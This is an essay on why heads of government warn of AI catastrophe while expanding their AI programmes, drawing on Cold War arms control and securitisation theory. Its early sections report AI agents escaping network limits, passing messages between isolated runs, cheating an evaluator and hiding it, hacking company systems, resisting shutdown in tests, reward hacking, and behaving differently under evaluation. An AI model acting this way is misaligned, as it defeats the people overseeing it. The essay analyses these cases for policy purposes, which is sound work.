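# Why national leaders warn of AI catastrophe while speeding up their own AI programmes

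## The puzzle and its possible explanations

Since 2017, and much more often since 2023, presidents and prime ministers have warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control or threaten human survival. Many of them lead governments that are also funding AI, loosening the rules on it or building it into their armed forces. China's president, Xi Jinping, both promoted AI and warned about it when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. He valued China's core "smart economy" industries at a trillion yuan or more and praised AI Plus, the state's programme for spreading AI through the economy. Later in the speech, he urged governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (Xi, 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, official text).

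Governments often promote a technology while guarding against its dangers. They subsidise aircraft makers and also ground unsafe aircraft. Xi presented his AI policy in a similar way: he wanted AI to gallop "with both speed and stability". But aviation regulators can tell a safe aircraft from an unsafe one, while nobody has a reliable way to keep highly autonomous AI under control. A leader who means the warning literally is therefore adding to a danger that his government does not know how to contain. Why would a leader do that? And do the warnings make it any easier for states to agree on limits?

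### What the terms cover

A national leader is a head of state or head of government. This excludes others who speak about AI in similar language, including António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and company executives such as Dario Amodei of the AI developer Anthropic. National leaders may borrow their phrases, but none of these people directs a state's AI spending or army.

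A catastrophe warning is a public statement by a national leader that AI could cause mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Speeches about lost jobs or faked videos do not count.

Loss of control means AI systems acting in ways that people can no longer direct, correct or stop. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) plots twelve scenarios from the research literature by severity and persistence, using economic impact as a stand-in for both, and sorts them into three degrees: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. A catastrophe warning concerns the most extreme degree. Xi did not say which degree he meant, so his sentence is a borderline case, and much of the argument about Chinese intentions depends on how it is read.

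Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. In September 2026, the US government began to call AI in general "super intelligence", so an American official who has used the term since then may mean any AI, including an ordinary chatbot.

A national AI programme is whatever a government does to build AI capacity, whether through money, computing power, chips, energy, deregulation or military adoption. A safety agreement is a commitment between states to limit, test, monitor or exchange information about dangerous AI. It can range from a joint declaration, which lets a leader keep the whole programme, to a binding treaty.

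### Why researchers take loss of control seriously

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to assess the science of AI for all governments. Its forty members come from every region, include people from the United States, China and Russia, and serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their states. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the panel (2026) wrote that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey instructions, and that cases of disobedience are accumulating. An AI agent is a system that plans and acts towards a goal by itself, using tools such as a web browser or command line. To avoid being shut down, AI systems have violated their safety instructions in laboratory tests.

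The worry stems from how developers make these systems. They train an agent by rewarding behaviour that scores well, rather than writing its goals line by line. The agent can learn to earn the reward without doing what its makers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking, and it may carry the habit into new settings. Developers rely mainly on testing to catch this, but the panel reported that leading systems increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and can produce misleading results. Speed is another concern. AI developers reportedly use AI to write 75 per cent of their new code, and some forecasters expect this to accelerate progress until people are trying to supervise systems that can outsmart them.

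Until the summer of 2026, most of this evidence came from laboratories. Between May and July, AI agents in cybersecurity training and tests at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, got round network restrictions, passed messages between runs that were meant to stay separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human directed the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released in September as national leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose software had attacked it (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). The immediate damage was limited. The episode can hardly account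 for the wording of Xi's speech on 17 July, which he gave one day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack and four days before OpenAI said that its models were responsible.

Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, argued that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that the incident had brought all three together outside a laboratory. In its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel said the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its graver concern was that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal it. Better network security would help with the first problem but might do little about the second,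 since a more capable agent could plan around the safeguards.

*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argues that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery, and so drew attention away from legal liability, a tool that already works. The paper has a point about responsibility, since a company ran the tests and a company left the openings. However, the panel also found that the agents looked for the openings, used them and hid some of what they did. Liability law would give OpenAI a reason to prevent this but would not tell its engineers how.

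Nobody knows how likely the worst outcome is. The panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and added that stopping these agents does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones. The International AI Safety Report of 2025, an earlier expert assessment that Bengio also led, recorded that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some think it likely, and some see a modest likelihood that deserves attention because the harm would be so great (quoted in e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*). Estimates of "p(doom)", the shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe, are also hard to compare, because some people mean extinction by it and others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). Roman Yampolskiy, an AI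 safety researcher, puts his p(doom) at 99 per cent or higher.

The sharpest academic scepticism comes from Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, and a habit of describing machines as if they were people. They collected the papers in September 2024, well before AI agents broke into anyone's systems, so their verdict applies more to the quality of the older argument than to the present evidence. Still, a leader who warned of extinction in 2023 was relying on a literature with serious weaknesses. A leader who does so now has stronger evidence that control can fail, but no better basis for estimating the probability of catastrophe.

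Waiting until the risk can be measured may be a mistake. The panel observed in July that policymakers need evidence before they act, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to use it. A leader can sensibly warn of a risk that no one can measure, which is one reason a warning alone is weak evidence of what the speaker believes.

### Three groups of leaders

Some leaders warn of AI catastrophe while speeding up their own programmes. Xi is the clearest case, because he commands one of the world's two largest national AI programmes and has spoken at his own AI conference about losing control of AI.

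Other leaders speed up AI development and deny the danger. Donald Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the people now predicting that AI "is going to kill us all" had been wrong about the climate too (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). His position is consistent, since he sees no danger that would be a reason to slow down.

A larger number of leaders could warn without having a major AI programme of their own. Pope Francis, who was a head of state as sovereign of Vatican City, wrote in his message for the World Day of Peace in January 2024, which was devoted to AI, that technical advances were giving people some options that might endanger human survival. Vatican City builds no AI models, and most countries are closer to its position than to China's. In 2025 the United States held 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest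 known AI clusters, China 15 per cent and all other countries 10 per cent, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. When leaders of these other countries call for restraint in developing the most advanced AI, they are asking others to give something up.

The contradiction in the title applies only to the few leaders who both warn of AI catastrophe and speed up their own programmes. The decisions of some of them affect everyone else, because a safety agreement without the states that build the most advanced systems would not cover those systems.

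### Five explanations

Leaders who fear AI may still speed up its development if no country can make itself safe by stopping. Suppose two governments are each choosing whether to slow down or race. If only one slows down, the danger remains because the other is still building, and the country that slowed down also loses ground. Each may then race while wishing that both would stop. The panel's July report warned that pure competition between companies and between countries leads to a "race to the bottom", and some leaders describe their own position in similar terms. According to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), France's president, Emmanuel Macron, told the General Assembly that a global race to develop frontier models was already under way and that France would take part, but he also asked for the means to audit those models independently.

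A leader who sincerely fears AI catastrophe prefers mutual restraint even to winning the race, because a system that nobody controls is no use to the winner. Game theorists call a contest between such leaders an assurance game. Restraint holds in this game once each side is confident that the other is keeping to it. That makes it more hopeful than the better-known prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing whatever the other does. We would therefore expect a sincerely frightened leader to go on funding AI, but also to seek limits on both his own country and its rivals, offer inspections if the other side does the same, and spend money at home on testing and control research. He might still refuse a particular deal, because verification of AI systems remains an unsolved problem and he has good reason to avoid a promise that only he would keep.

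Race framing is a more self-interested explanation. Leaders describe AI as a contest between states that one side will win, so slowing down looks like losing. The catastrophe in such a speech tends to be the rival's victory, and the remedy is more AI in the speaker's own country. If this explanation is right, the speech should be followed, probably within a budget cycle or two, by money, power stations, quicker permits for data centres and lighter regulation, along with attempts to hold the rival back and few limits on domestic developers. The natural audience is a legislature or investors. One difficulty is that Trump manages without the warning. He told the General Assembly that his government would encourage AI, "not rein it in". If denying the danger serves the purpose equally well, a leader who chooses to sound frightened must be getting something else from it.

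Some governments may warn of AI catastrophe to justify more control at home. A threat to survival makes people accept measures that they would otherwise resist, a process that scholars of international relations call securitisation. Xi accompanied his call for human control of AI with a list that included new laws, "technological monitoring" and emergency response systems. Any serious safety policy would need these too, so the motive has to be judged by whom the measures restrain. If the warning serves domestic control, licensing and monitoring should fall mainly on private companies, on users and on what chatbots may say about politics, while the state's own security services and army carry on as before. A government worried about runaway systems would concentrate on the most capable models, whoever owns them.

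Leaders can also warn of AI catastrophe to gain status, because a shared danger calls for international meetings and the host has some say over the rules. *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum of specialists published by Stanford's DigiChina, treats the Shanghai gathering as a venue for Beijing to offer the world an alternative model of AI development. Zheng (2026), in *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence*, reads Xi's speech there as a claim to a leading role in setting global standards. Xi used the speech to celebrate the arrival in Shanghai of a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization and to promise developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. If leaders are seeking status, we should expect summits, new bodies with headquarters in the speaker's own country, and declarations that many states sign because they require little. We should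 also expect leaders to lose enthusiasm when someone else is the host. Middle-sized powers should find this route to status especially attractive, since hosting a summit costs much less than building a frontier model.

The last explanation is that leaders repeat what experts and companies tell them, without any strategy. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Von der Leyen repeated its wording to the European Parliament that September, as Bareis and colleagues note. Such warnings have continued. Amodei told the UN in September 2026 that badly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole", according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). If leaders are mostly repeating others, their wording should closely match expert statements,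 appear soon after them and disappear when the advisers change. Their policies should either barely reflect the warning or follow the proposals of whoever supplied the words.

### How to tell them apart

All of these explanations are compatible with a national AI programme that keeps growing. A leader who fears extinction would fund new data centres after warning about it, and so would one who wants applause at a summit, so the spending alone doesn't show that the warning was hypocritical. The explanations can be told apart by checking four things for each warning: what the leader said, to which audience, what the government did over the next one to two years, and what states agreed.

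The exact words come first because paraphrase tends to blur the source of the danger, so that "AI may escape us" and "our enemies may get it first" can become the same headline. The audience matters because a leader who warns foreign diplomats and then reassures investors at home is probably telling each group what it wants to hear, whereas one who repeats an unwelcome warning to people who would profit from ignoring it is taking some risk. Government action carries more weight than either because statements commit a leader to almost nothing. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk and look for acts that a bluffer would avoid, such as accepting inspectors. Finally, agreements show whether a leader would take on a duty when another state offered to share it.

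The period of one to two years allows for a budget and a round of legislation. A shorter period would credit speeches with decisions that officials had made months before, and over a longer one elections and new technology would obscure the effect of any speech. With this period, the evidence is uneven because governments have had time to act on the warnings of 2023 and 2024, but by December 2026 less than five months had passed since Xi spoke in Shanghai.

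Leaders can also have several motives at once. A president can fear AI, enjoy hosting a summit about it and use the fear to get a budget passed. Ministries may also pursue policies that the speechwriters never considered. The method is better at ruling out explanations than at finding a single true one. If a government rejects every reciprocal limit, including those it could verify, it is hard to believe that sincere fear is the main motive, whatever the leader feels in private.

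## Nuclear warnings and arms control, 1945 to 1987

Like leaders who warn about AI today, American presidents during the Cold War warned that nuclear weapons could end civilisation, while the US stockpile grew from nine warheads in 1946 to more than 31,000 in 1967. Deudney (2024), a political scientist, calls these weapons a means of "species suicide" that a handful of great powers nonetheless rushed to build. Eighty years have passed, so we can check which warnings led to an agreement, how long it took and what had changed in the meantime.

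The table lists four warnings and the number of warheads each side held in the year of the warning and in the year of the agreement. The American counts come from declassified US Department of Defense figures, and the Soviet counts are historians' estimates. The counts are rounded in every row except the first.

| Warning | US / Soviet warheads | Agreement | US / Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
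| Baruch, June 1946 | 9 / 0 | None | |
| Eisenhower, December 1953 | 1,200 / 120 | International Atomic Energy Agency, 1957 | 5,500 / 650 |
| Kennedy, September 1961 | 22,200 / 2,500 | Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 28,100 / 4,200 |
| Reagan and Gorbachev, November 1985 | 23,400 / 40,000 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | 23,600 / 40,000 |

The United States never had fewer warheads at the agreement than at the warning before it.

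### Baruch's plan and the Bikini tests, 1946

In January 1946 the new UN General Assembly's first resolution created an Atomic Energy Commission to plan for the elimination of atomic weapons. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Harry Truman had chosen as the American delegate, spoke at its opening session on 14 June. "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead," he told the other delegations.

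Baruch's plan grew out of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of that spring. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy*, the report's lead drafter was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the building of the bomb. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, from uranium mining to enrichment, and inspect the rest. Once the authority was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had. Baruch added penalties for cheating that no government could veto in the Security Council.

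Seventeen days after the speech, American forces dropped an atomic bomb on a fleet of target ships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, and on 25 July they exploded another underwater. Both bombs came from a very small stock. The government had announced the tests in January, so their timing is weak evidence of whether Baruch meant what he said. Truman's July letter to Baruch is better evidence. He wrote that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure nobody else could arm against it.

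On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks before working out the controls. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviets opposed the American plan because they wanted nuclear weapons before accepting any plan that might leave the Americans with a monopoly. In December ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

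According to an account reproduced in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report won support because many people expected any future major war to be atomic, and because the Second World War had persuaded both the public and officials that ordinary politics had failed. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) found that this support could be broad yet tenuous and cynical, since an official could back international control because he expected the other side to refuse it.

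The plan also demanded an unusual amount of trust. The lecture slides of Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) explain that the planners feared an aggressor with only a few bombs could always win by striking cities, which had no defence against them. If a few hidden bombs could decide a war, inspectors who found nearly all of them would still have failed. The planners therefore insisted on ownership of the mines and plants themselves, which Stalin's government was never likely to allow on its soil.

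### Eisenhower and "Atoms for Peace", 1953 to 1957

By the end of 1953 both superpowers had new leaders and had tested thermonuclear devices. President Dwight Eisenhower told the UN General Assembly on 8 December that to do nothing would be to accept "the probability of civilization destroyed". He proposed that governments contribute uranium and other fissile material (which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) to an international agency for use in power stations, medicine and farming.

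Less than six weeks before the speech, Eisenhower had approved a national security policy that treated nuclear weapons as no less available for use than other munitions. Less than three months after the speech, the United States set off the largest explosion it has ever produced, again at Bikini. The number of American warheads grew about fifteenfold between 1953 and 1960.

The proposal served the same strategy as the bombs, so this was probably not plain hypocrisy. A leader can sincerely fear a catastrophe and still design a remedy that sets his rival back more than himself. Eisenhower's advisers worried less about losing a few cities than about a Soviet surprise attack large enough to destroy America's capacity to mobilise for war. Any material Moscow gave the agency could not be used in that attack. Two days after the speech, Eisenhower noted in his diary that the United States could give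 two or three times as much material as the Russians and still improve its relative position.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in July 1957. It succeeded where Baruch had failed largely because it did not require either superpower to give up weapons. Its inspectors could check civilian material, a much smaller job than policing every mine and plant. But the programme around it also spread reactors and know-how. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion, in 1974, in a Canadian-supplied reactor using American heavy water.

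In the Soviet Union, a warning could be dangerous to the person who gave it. Georgy Malenkov, the prime minister, said in March 1954 that a new world war would end world civilisation. His rivals in the Communist Party held that such a war would destroy only capitalism, and made him retract his statement. They used it against him when they removed him from office the following year. His warning is among the easiest of the period to believe, because he gained nothing from it.

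### Kennedy, Cuba and the test ban, 1961 to 1963

President John F. Kennedy told the UN General Assembly on 25 September 1961 that "the weapons of war must be abolished before they abolish us." He challenged the Soviet Union to a "peace race", and the next day signed a law creating a US arms control agency. But he had resumed underground nuclear tests ten days before the speech, after the Soviet Union ended a three-year pause in testing, and was speeding up missile production. In October the Soviet Union exploded the most powerful bomb ever tested, at about fifty megatons.

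The speech produced no results for a year. In October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba, and for thirteen days the two governments came closer to nuclear war than at any other time. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, moved quickly afterwards, agreeing on a direct communications link in June 1963. On 5 August their foreign ministers and Britain's signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

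The Cuban missile crisis gave Kennedy and Khrushchev a reason to agree on the 1963 test ban treaty, but it doesn't explain why the treaty left out underground tests. Aircraft outside Soviet territory could collect fallout from an atmospheric explosion. The Americans wanted inspections on Soviet soil to tell small underground tests from earthquakes, but the two sides could not agree on how many. The treaty therefore banned roughly those tests that could be detected from a distance. Kennedy also promised his generals a vigorous underground testing programme in return for their support for the treaty in the Senate. The United States conducted more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it.

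Neither side changed its leader between the warning and the agreement, and the arsenals were far from equal. The test ban reduced fallout, which mattered to people's health, but it hardly slowed the arms race.

### Reagan and Gorbachev, 1985 to 1987

On 21 November 1985, after their first summit, in Geneva, President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan had used the sentence since 1982, during a large military build-up that included new missiles in Western Europe, but no Soviet leader had signed it before. Leaders still make such statements. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

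This time, a treaty requiring the destruction of weapons followed two years later. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 8 December 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them by the summer of 1991, and the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many as the United States.

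Several things changed around the same time before the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, so it is hard to tell which of them led to it. The two arsenals were so closely matched that neither side could hope to pull ahead. In late 1983 a NATO exercise alarmed Soviet intelligence, and Reagan wrote in his diary that the Russians might truly fear an American attack. Gorbachev took power in March 1985 and wanted to spend less on arms. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986. At Reykjavik that October, the two leaders came close to agreeing to abolish nuclear weapons altogether, but the deal failed over Reagan's plan for a missile shield in space. The treaty became possible after Gorbachev agreed in February 1987 to negotiate on intermediate-range missiles separately.

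Gorbachev's most persuasive act was to let inspectors in. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, American officials could monitor the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk, in the Urals region, for thirteen years, while Soviet and later Russian officials did the same at a plant in Utah. A government that planned to cheat would have been unlikely to agree to this, so the concession gave Washington better evidence of Soviet intentions than the 1985 Geneva statement that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The United States left the treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of breaking it.

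Four conditions might turn a warning into an agreement, but all three agreements share only one, a workable means of checking compliance. A frightening crisis preceded the test ban and perhaps the INF Treaty, but not the IAEA. New leaders mattered in the 1950s and 1980s, but Kennedy and Khrushchev agreed the test ban without a change of leadership on either side. Rough parity existed only for the INF Treaty. Four cases are too few to prove a general rule, and governments mostly chose to negotiate about things they could check. Still, Baruch's plan, the only one of the four to fail, had the most public alarm behind it and the hardest inspection problem.

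### How leaders turn a danger into a security emergency

The theory of securitisation, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security* (1998), explains how a problem leaves ordinary politics. Kennedy's television address of 22 October 1962 is an example. Speaking with the authority of the president, he declared that Soviet missiles in Cuba threatened the survival of the United States and its neighbours, which were the "referent object", the theory's term for what needs protection. His audience, including the American public and allied governments, had to accept this claim. He used their acceptance to justify an exceptional measure, a naval blockade that he called a quarantine because a blockade is an act of war.

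An attempt to have a danger treated as an emergency fails if the audience does not accept the claim, however real the danger. A danger can also be real without anyone treating it as an emergency. In 1962 the Soviet Union already had a few dozen missiles on its own territory that could reach American cities, but no president had ordered a blockade over them.

Buzan and Wæver later used the word macrosecuritisation for cases in which the thing to protect is larger than a state, such as the West, socialism or the human species. During the Cold War each bloc persuaded its members that the struggle against the other came before their own quarrels. Baruch went further by naming humanity as the thing under threat, and the exceptional measure he proposed was for states to give up sovereignty over their uranium. But nobody holds office as humanity's representative, and his audience was governments,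 each answerable to people at home who had their own idea of what needed protection.

A state can appeal to the interests of humanity and to its own national interests on the same day. When China exploded its first atomic bomb, on 16 October 1964, it called for a summit of all countries to ban nuclear weapons completely. The ban would have constrained the Americans and Soviets far more than China, which had almost no nuclear weapons to destroy. *Chinese Macrosecuritization*, a book on how the People's Republic has positioned itself in global security debates, includes anti-nuclear campaigning among its cases and examines how talk of protecting humanity has affected Chinese politics at home and abroad.

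### Sears on why appeals to humanity lose

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, studied these failures in his doctoral thesis, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (University of Toronto, 2023). He asked why states do so little about threats to everyone when security policy is supposed to be about survival. He surveyed ten attempts to have humanity as a whole treated as needing protection, and examined three closely: the international control of atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014 onwards.

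His test had two parts. Someone with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue must have presented it as a threat to humanity's existence and proposed extraordinary action. States must then have responded in a way that was "sufficient to reduce or neutralize the danger". He judged nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, the ozone hole and nuclear winter to be at least partial successes. Nuclear winter is the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests worldwide. He judged AI, climate change, biodiversity loss, the prohibition of nuclear weapons and the control of atomic energy to be failures.

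In Sears's account, the deciding factor is whether the great powers agree. In each case, a story that the technology threatens everybody, and so requires mutual restraint, competes with a story that a rival threatens the nation, and so requires strength. Sears gave three conditions that favour the national story: an unstable distribution of power between states, influential domestic groups with an interest in rivalry, and leaders who believe the rival is the greater danger. All three were present in 1946. The American monopoly could not last, the armed services wanted the bomb, and neither Truman nor Stalin trusted the other.

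Fear of a rival can easily outweigh fear of extinction, even for a leader who takes extinction seriously. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) suggests that a rational leader might accept a 10 per cent chance of human extinction over a 99 per cent chance of losing a war. If the gamble removes the danger of defeat, it makes sense to anyone who thinks defeat is more than about a tenth as bad as extinction (0.10 divided by 0.99). Leaders at war have often talked as if defeat were the end of everything. The calculation changes if the rival also gambles, because the total risk of extinction rises and one side still loses.

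Sears died in March 2023, soon after finishing the thesis, and some of the best objections to it come from a colleague who admired it. Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, asked whether the Biological Weapons Convention can count as a success, given that the Soviet Union signed it and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The convention had no inspection system. If it counts as a failure, the list of successes gets shorter, and verification looks more important than agreement among the great powers. Belfield also suggested that the thesis could have used the 1972 limits on missile defences as a case of great-power co-operation.

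Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), however, argue in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* that no attempt to securitise nuclear weapons or climate change on behalf of humanity has worked so far. They look for the reason in how people think about time, since those who hear a warning of extinction have to imagine that humanity's time could run out. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) argues that governments have been slow to give up nuclear weapons because they have believed that the weapons make war less frequent, even though relying on them is likely to lead to catastrophe in the long run.

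Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, is closer to Sears and argues that the strategic culture of rival great powers made deterrence intellectually respectable and hid the case for protecting the species. But Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask whether a security policy in humanity's name would protect people or merely extend power across the globe. Baruch's authority, which would have owned the world's uranium and punished offenders without a veto, might worry them for this reason.

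Sears's argument explains the failure of the grand schemes better than it explains the modest agreements that rivals reached. Kennedy got the test ban through the Senate by assuring the generals that the nation would lose nothing. Eisenhower expected the international atomic agency he proposed to improve America's position. Appeals to humanity may have helped to start these negotiations, but governments reached agreement out of national interest, which also kept the agreements modest.

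### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

AI governance researchers borrow heavily from this history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews models of an AI race based on the nuclear arms race, and a proposal that rival AI powers could coexist if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. It also notes a study that prefers the space race as an analogy. Prestige drove the spending in that race, a motive that fits governments hosting AI summits fairly well. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* found both of the stories that Sears described, in tension with each other, across 25 statements by government agencies, technical bodies and the media.

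The dispute over who moves first is the best reason to take the nuclear comparison seriously. In 1946 Gromyko wanted the Americans to disarm before controls began, while Truman wanted the controls first. A country that leads in AI is in Truman's position if it is asked to stop while others catch up, and a country behind it has Stalin's reasons to suspect that a safety rule would keep it behind. But superintelligence does not exist yet, so no country has to give it up. That removes the obstacle that did the most harm in 1946, provided that governments agree on controls before somebody builds it.

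Ownership is a large difference between the early nuclear programmes and today's AI programmes. The American law of August 1946 made fissile material government property, and the Soviet state owned everything connected with its bomb, so Truman and Stalin could have ordered their programmes to stop. In the United States today, private companies develop the leading AI systems, and a president who promised a foreign government to slow them down would need legal powers over firms that have investors, customers and lobbyists. Governments do control much that these firms need, including export licences and permits for power stations. They could also bring the work inside the state, and *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), a paper on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as a person across most tasks), expects that to change the politics. People who use a system every day can judge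 its limits for themselves, but they would have no experience of a classified system with which to check what officials said about the threat.

Civilian use also complicated nuclear control. Many early proposals for international control began by observing that atomic energy could both help and destroy, as Zaidi and Dafoe point out. But inspectors can measure a rough physical boundary between the two uses, because most power reactors run on uranium enriched to about 5 per cent or less, whereas weapons use about 90 per cent. With AI, the same model may both draft a company's letters and break into its network. A ban on dangerous AI would have to define the danger by what a system can do, which developers often discover only after they have built it. It would also burden the many people who use AI for ordinary work, whereas the 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests deprived few voters of anything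 they would miss.

An AI agreement would be harder to verify than the 1987 missile treaty. Inspectors could count missiles because a missile has a known size and must leave its factory through a gate. An AI model is a file that somebody can copy to another country in hours. The closest thing to fissile material is the advanced chip, because few factories can make it and the largest data centres are visible from space. Inspectors might count chips, but a building full of them looks the same whether it is training a dangerous system or recommending films. To tell the difference, inspectors would need to examine the software, and the owner would fear that they were stealing it.

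Even an inspector with full access might learn less about an AI system than the officials at Votkinsk learned about missiles. The UN panel found that AI systems increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so their behaviour might change under inspection in a way that a missile's length does not.

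## The first AI race speeches, 2017 to 2022

On 1 September 2017, the first day of the Russian school year, President Vladimir Putin gave a televised "open lesson" in Yaroslavl. Most of his opening remarks were career advice. He said competition between countries was "always strong and even fierce", and that Russia needed new kinds of advances to keep its sovereignty. Organisers expected more than a million schoolchildren to watch online, according to Kremlin.ru's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017).

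At the same event, according to Associated Press' *Putin* (2017), he told the students that AI brought "colossal opportunities and threats that are difficult to predict now", and that whoever led the field "will be the ruler of the world". The headlines focused on the second remark, but Putin also said that nobody should win a monopoly. In the fuller wording printed by GantNews, an American news site, he promised that if Russia led, it would share its technology with the world as it already shared "atomic and nuclear technology". The Australian news agency's report, AAP's *Putin* (2017), adds his prediction that drones would fight future wars and that a side which lost its drones would have to surrender.

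Putin framed AI as a race, but Russia was behind, and a country that doesn't expect to win has good reason to dislike a monopoly, as Gromyko did in 1946. Putin's remarks were not a catastrophe warning, because he did not say what the threats were. He also gave up nothing by promising to share AI. The promise would apply only if Russia won, and Russia shares nuclear technology by selling reactors and fuel while keeping the warheads at home.

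Russia announced funding for AI two years later, but much of it never arrived. *Putin Wants Russia to Win the Artificial Intelligence Race* (Dubow, 2023) reports that the national AI strategy of 2019 allocated 66 billion roubles of federal funds, about a billion dollars. *Russia at the Forefront of Front-Line AI* (Buksha, 2025) gives a lower figure for the 2019 plans, 56.8 billion roubles up to 2024, and reports that by 2023 the government planned only 24.6 billion up to 2030. Between 2019 and 2023, Russia invaded Ukraine, the American chip designer Nvidia stopped selling to Russia, and many specialists emigrated.

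By 2026 Russian companies together had between 1.5 and 2.5 billion dollars to spend on AI hardware, while four American firms planned at least 635 billion in capital spending, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026). Most Russian models were adaptations of Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Anton Frolov, who runs generative AI at the state-owned Sberbank, told Maria Feshchuk (2026) of the Russian news site Vesti that Russia was about six months behind Chinese models and twelve behind the best American ones. Frolov has an interest in making Sberbank's models look competitive, and journalists who tested its GigaChat found that it failed some basic tasks. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, thinks Russia's AI problems predate the war and blames weak property rights and courts that cannot protect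 successful companies from the elite.

Putin's remark about drones has proved more accurate. Buksha reports that Russia focused its AI work on the battlefield, where computing power matters less. Some of its drones now navigate by comparing the ground with stored satellite images, so they can reach a target without a satellite signal or an operator.

### National strategies in Beijing, Paris and Washington

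China had published its plan six weeks before Putin spoke. The State Council, China's cabinet, wrote that AI had become "a new focus of international competition" and that China must build a first-mover advantage. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than a trillion yuan. In July 2026 Xi claimed a trillion yuan for the core of the "smart economy", which suggests that China reached the 2030 industry target early, if both figures cover the same industries.

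The plan set no overall budget. It relied on companies and private investors for much of the money, with state funds for basic research and tax breaks for small firms. It also called for civilian laboratories and the arms industry to work together on AI for military command and defence equipment.

China's AI plan was more specific about danger than Putin. It listed lost jobs, invasions of privacy, upset legal norms and strained international relations, and it called for "safe, reliable, and controllable" development. It came closest to discussing loss of control when it named "robot alienation", which probably means machines departing from the purposes people gave them, among the problems that countries should study together. The plan also called for using AI to help officials detect changes in the public's mood early and so maintain social stability. This gives some support to the suspicion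 that Chinese talk of AI safety serves the state's grip on society, although the plan justifies the monitoring by the benefits of AI rather than by fear of it.

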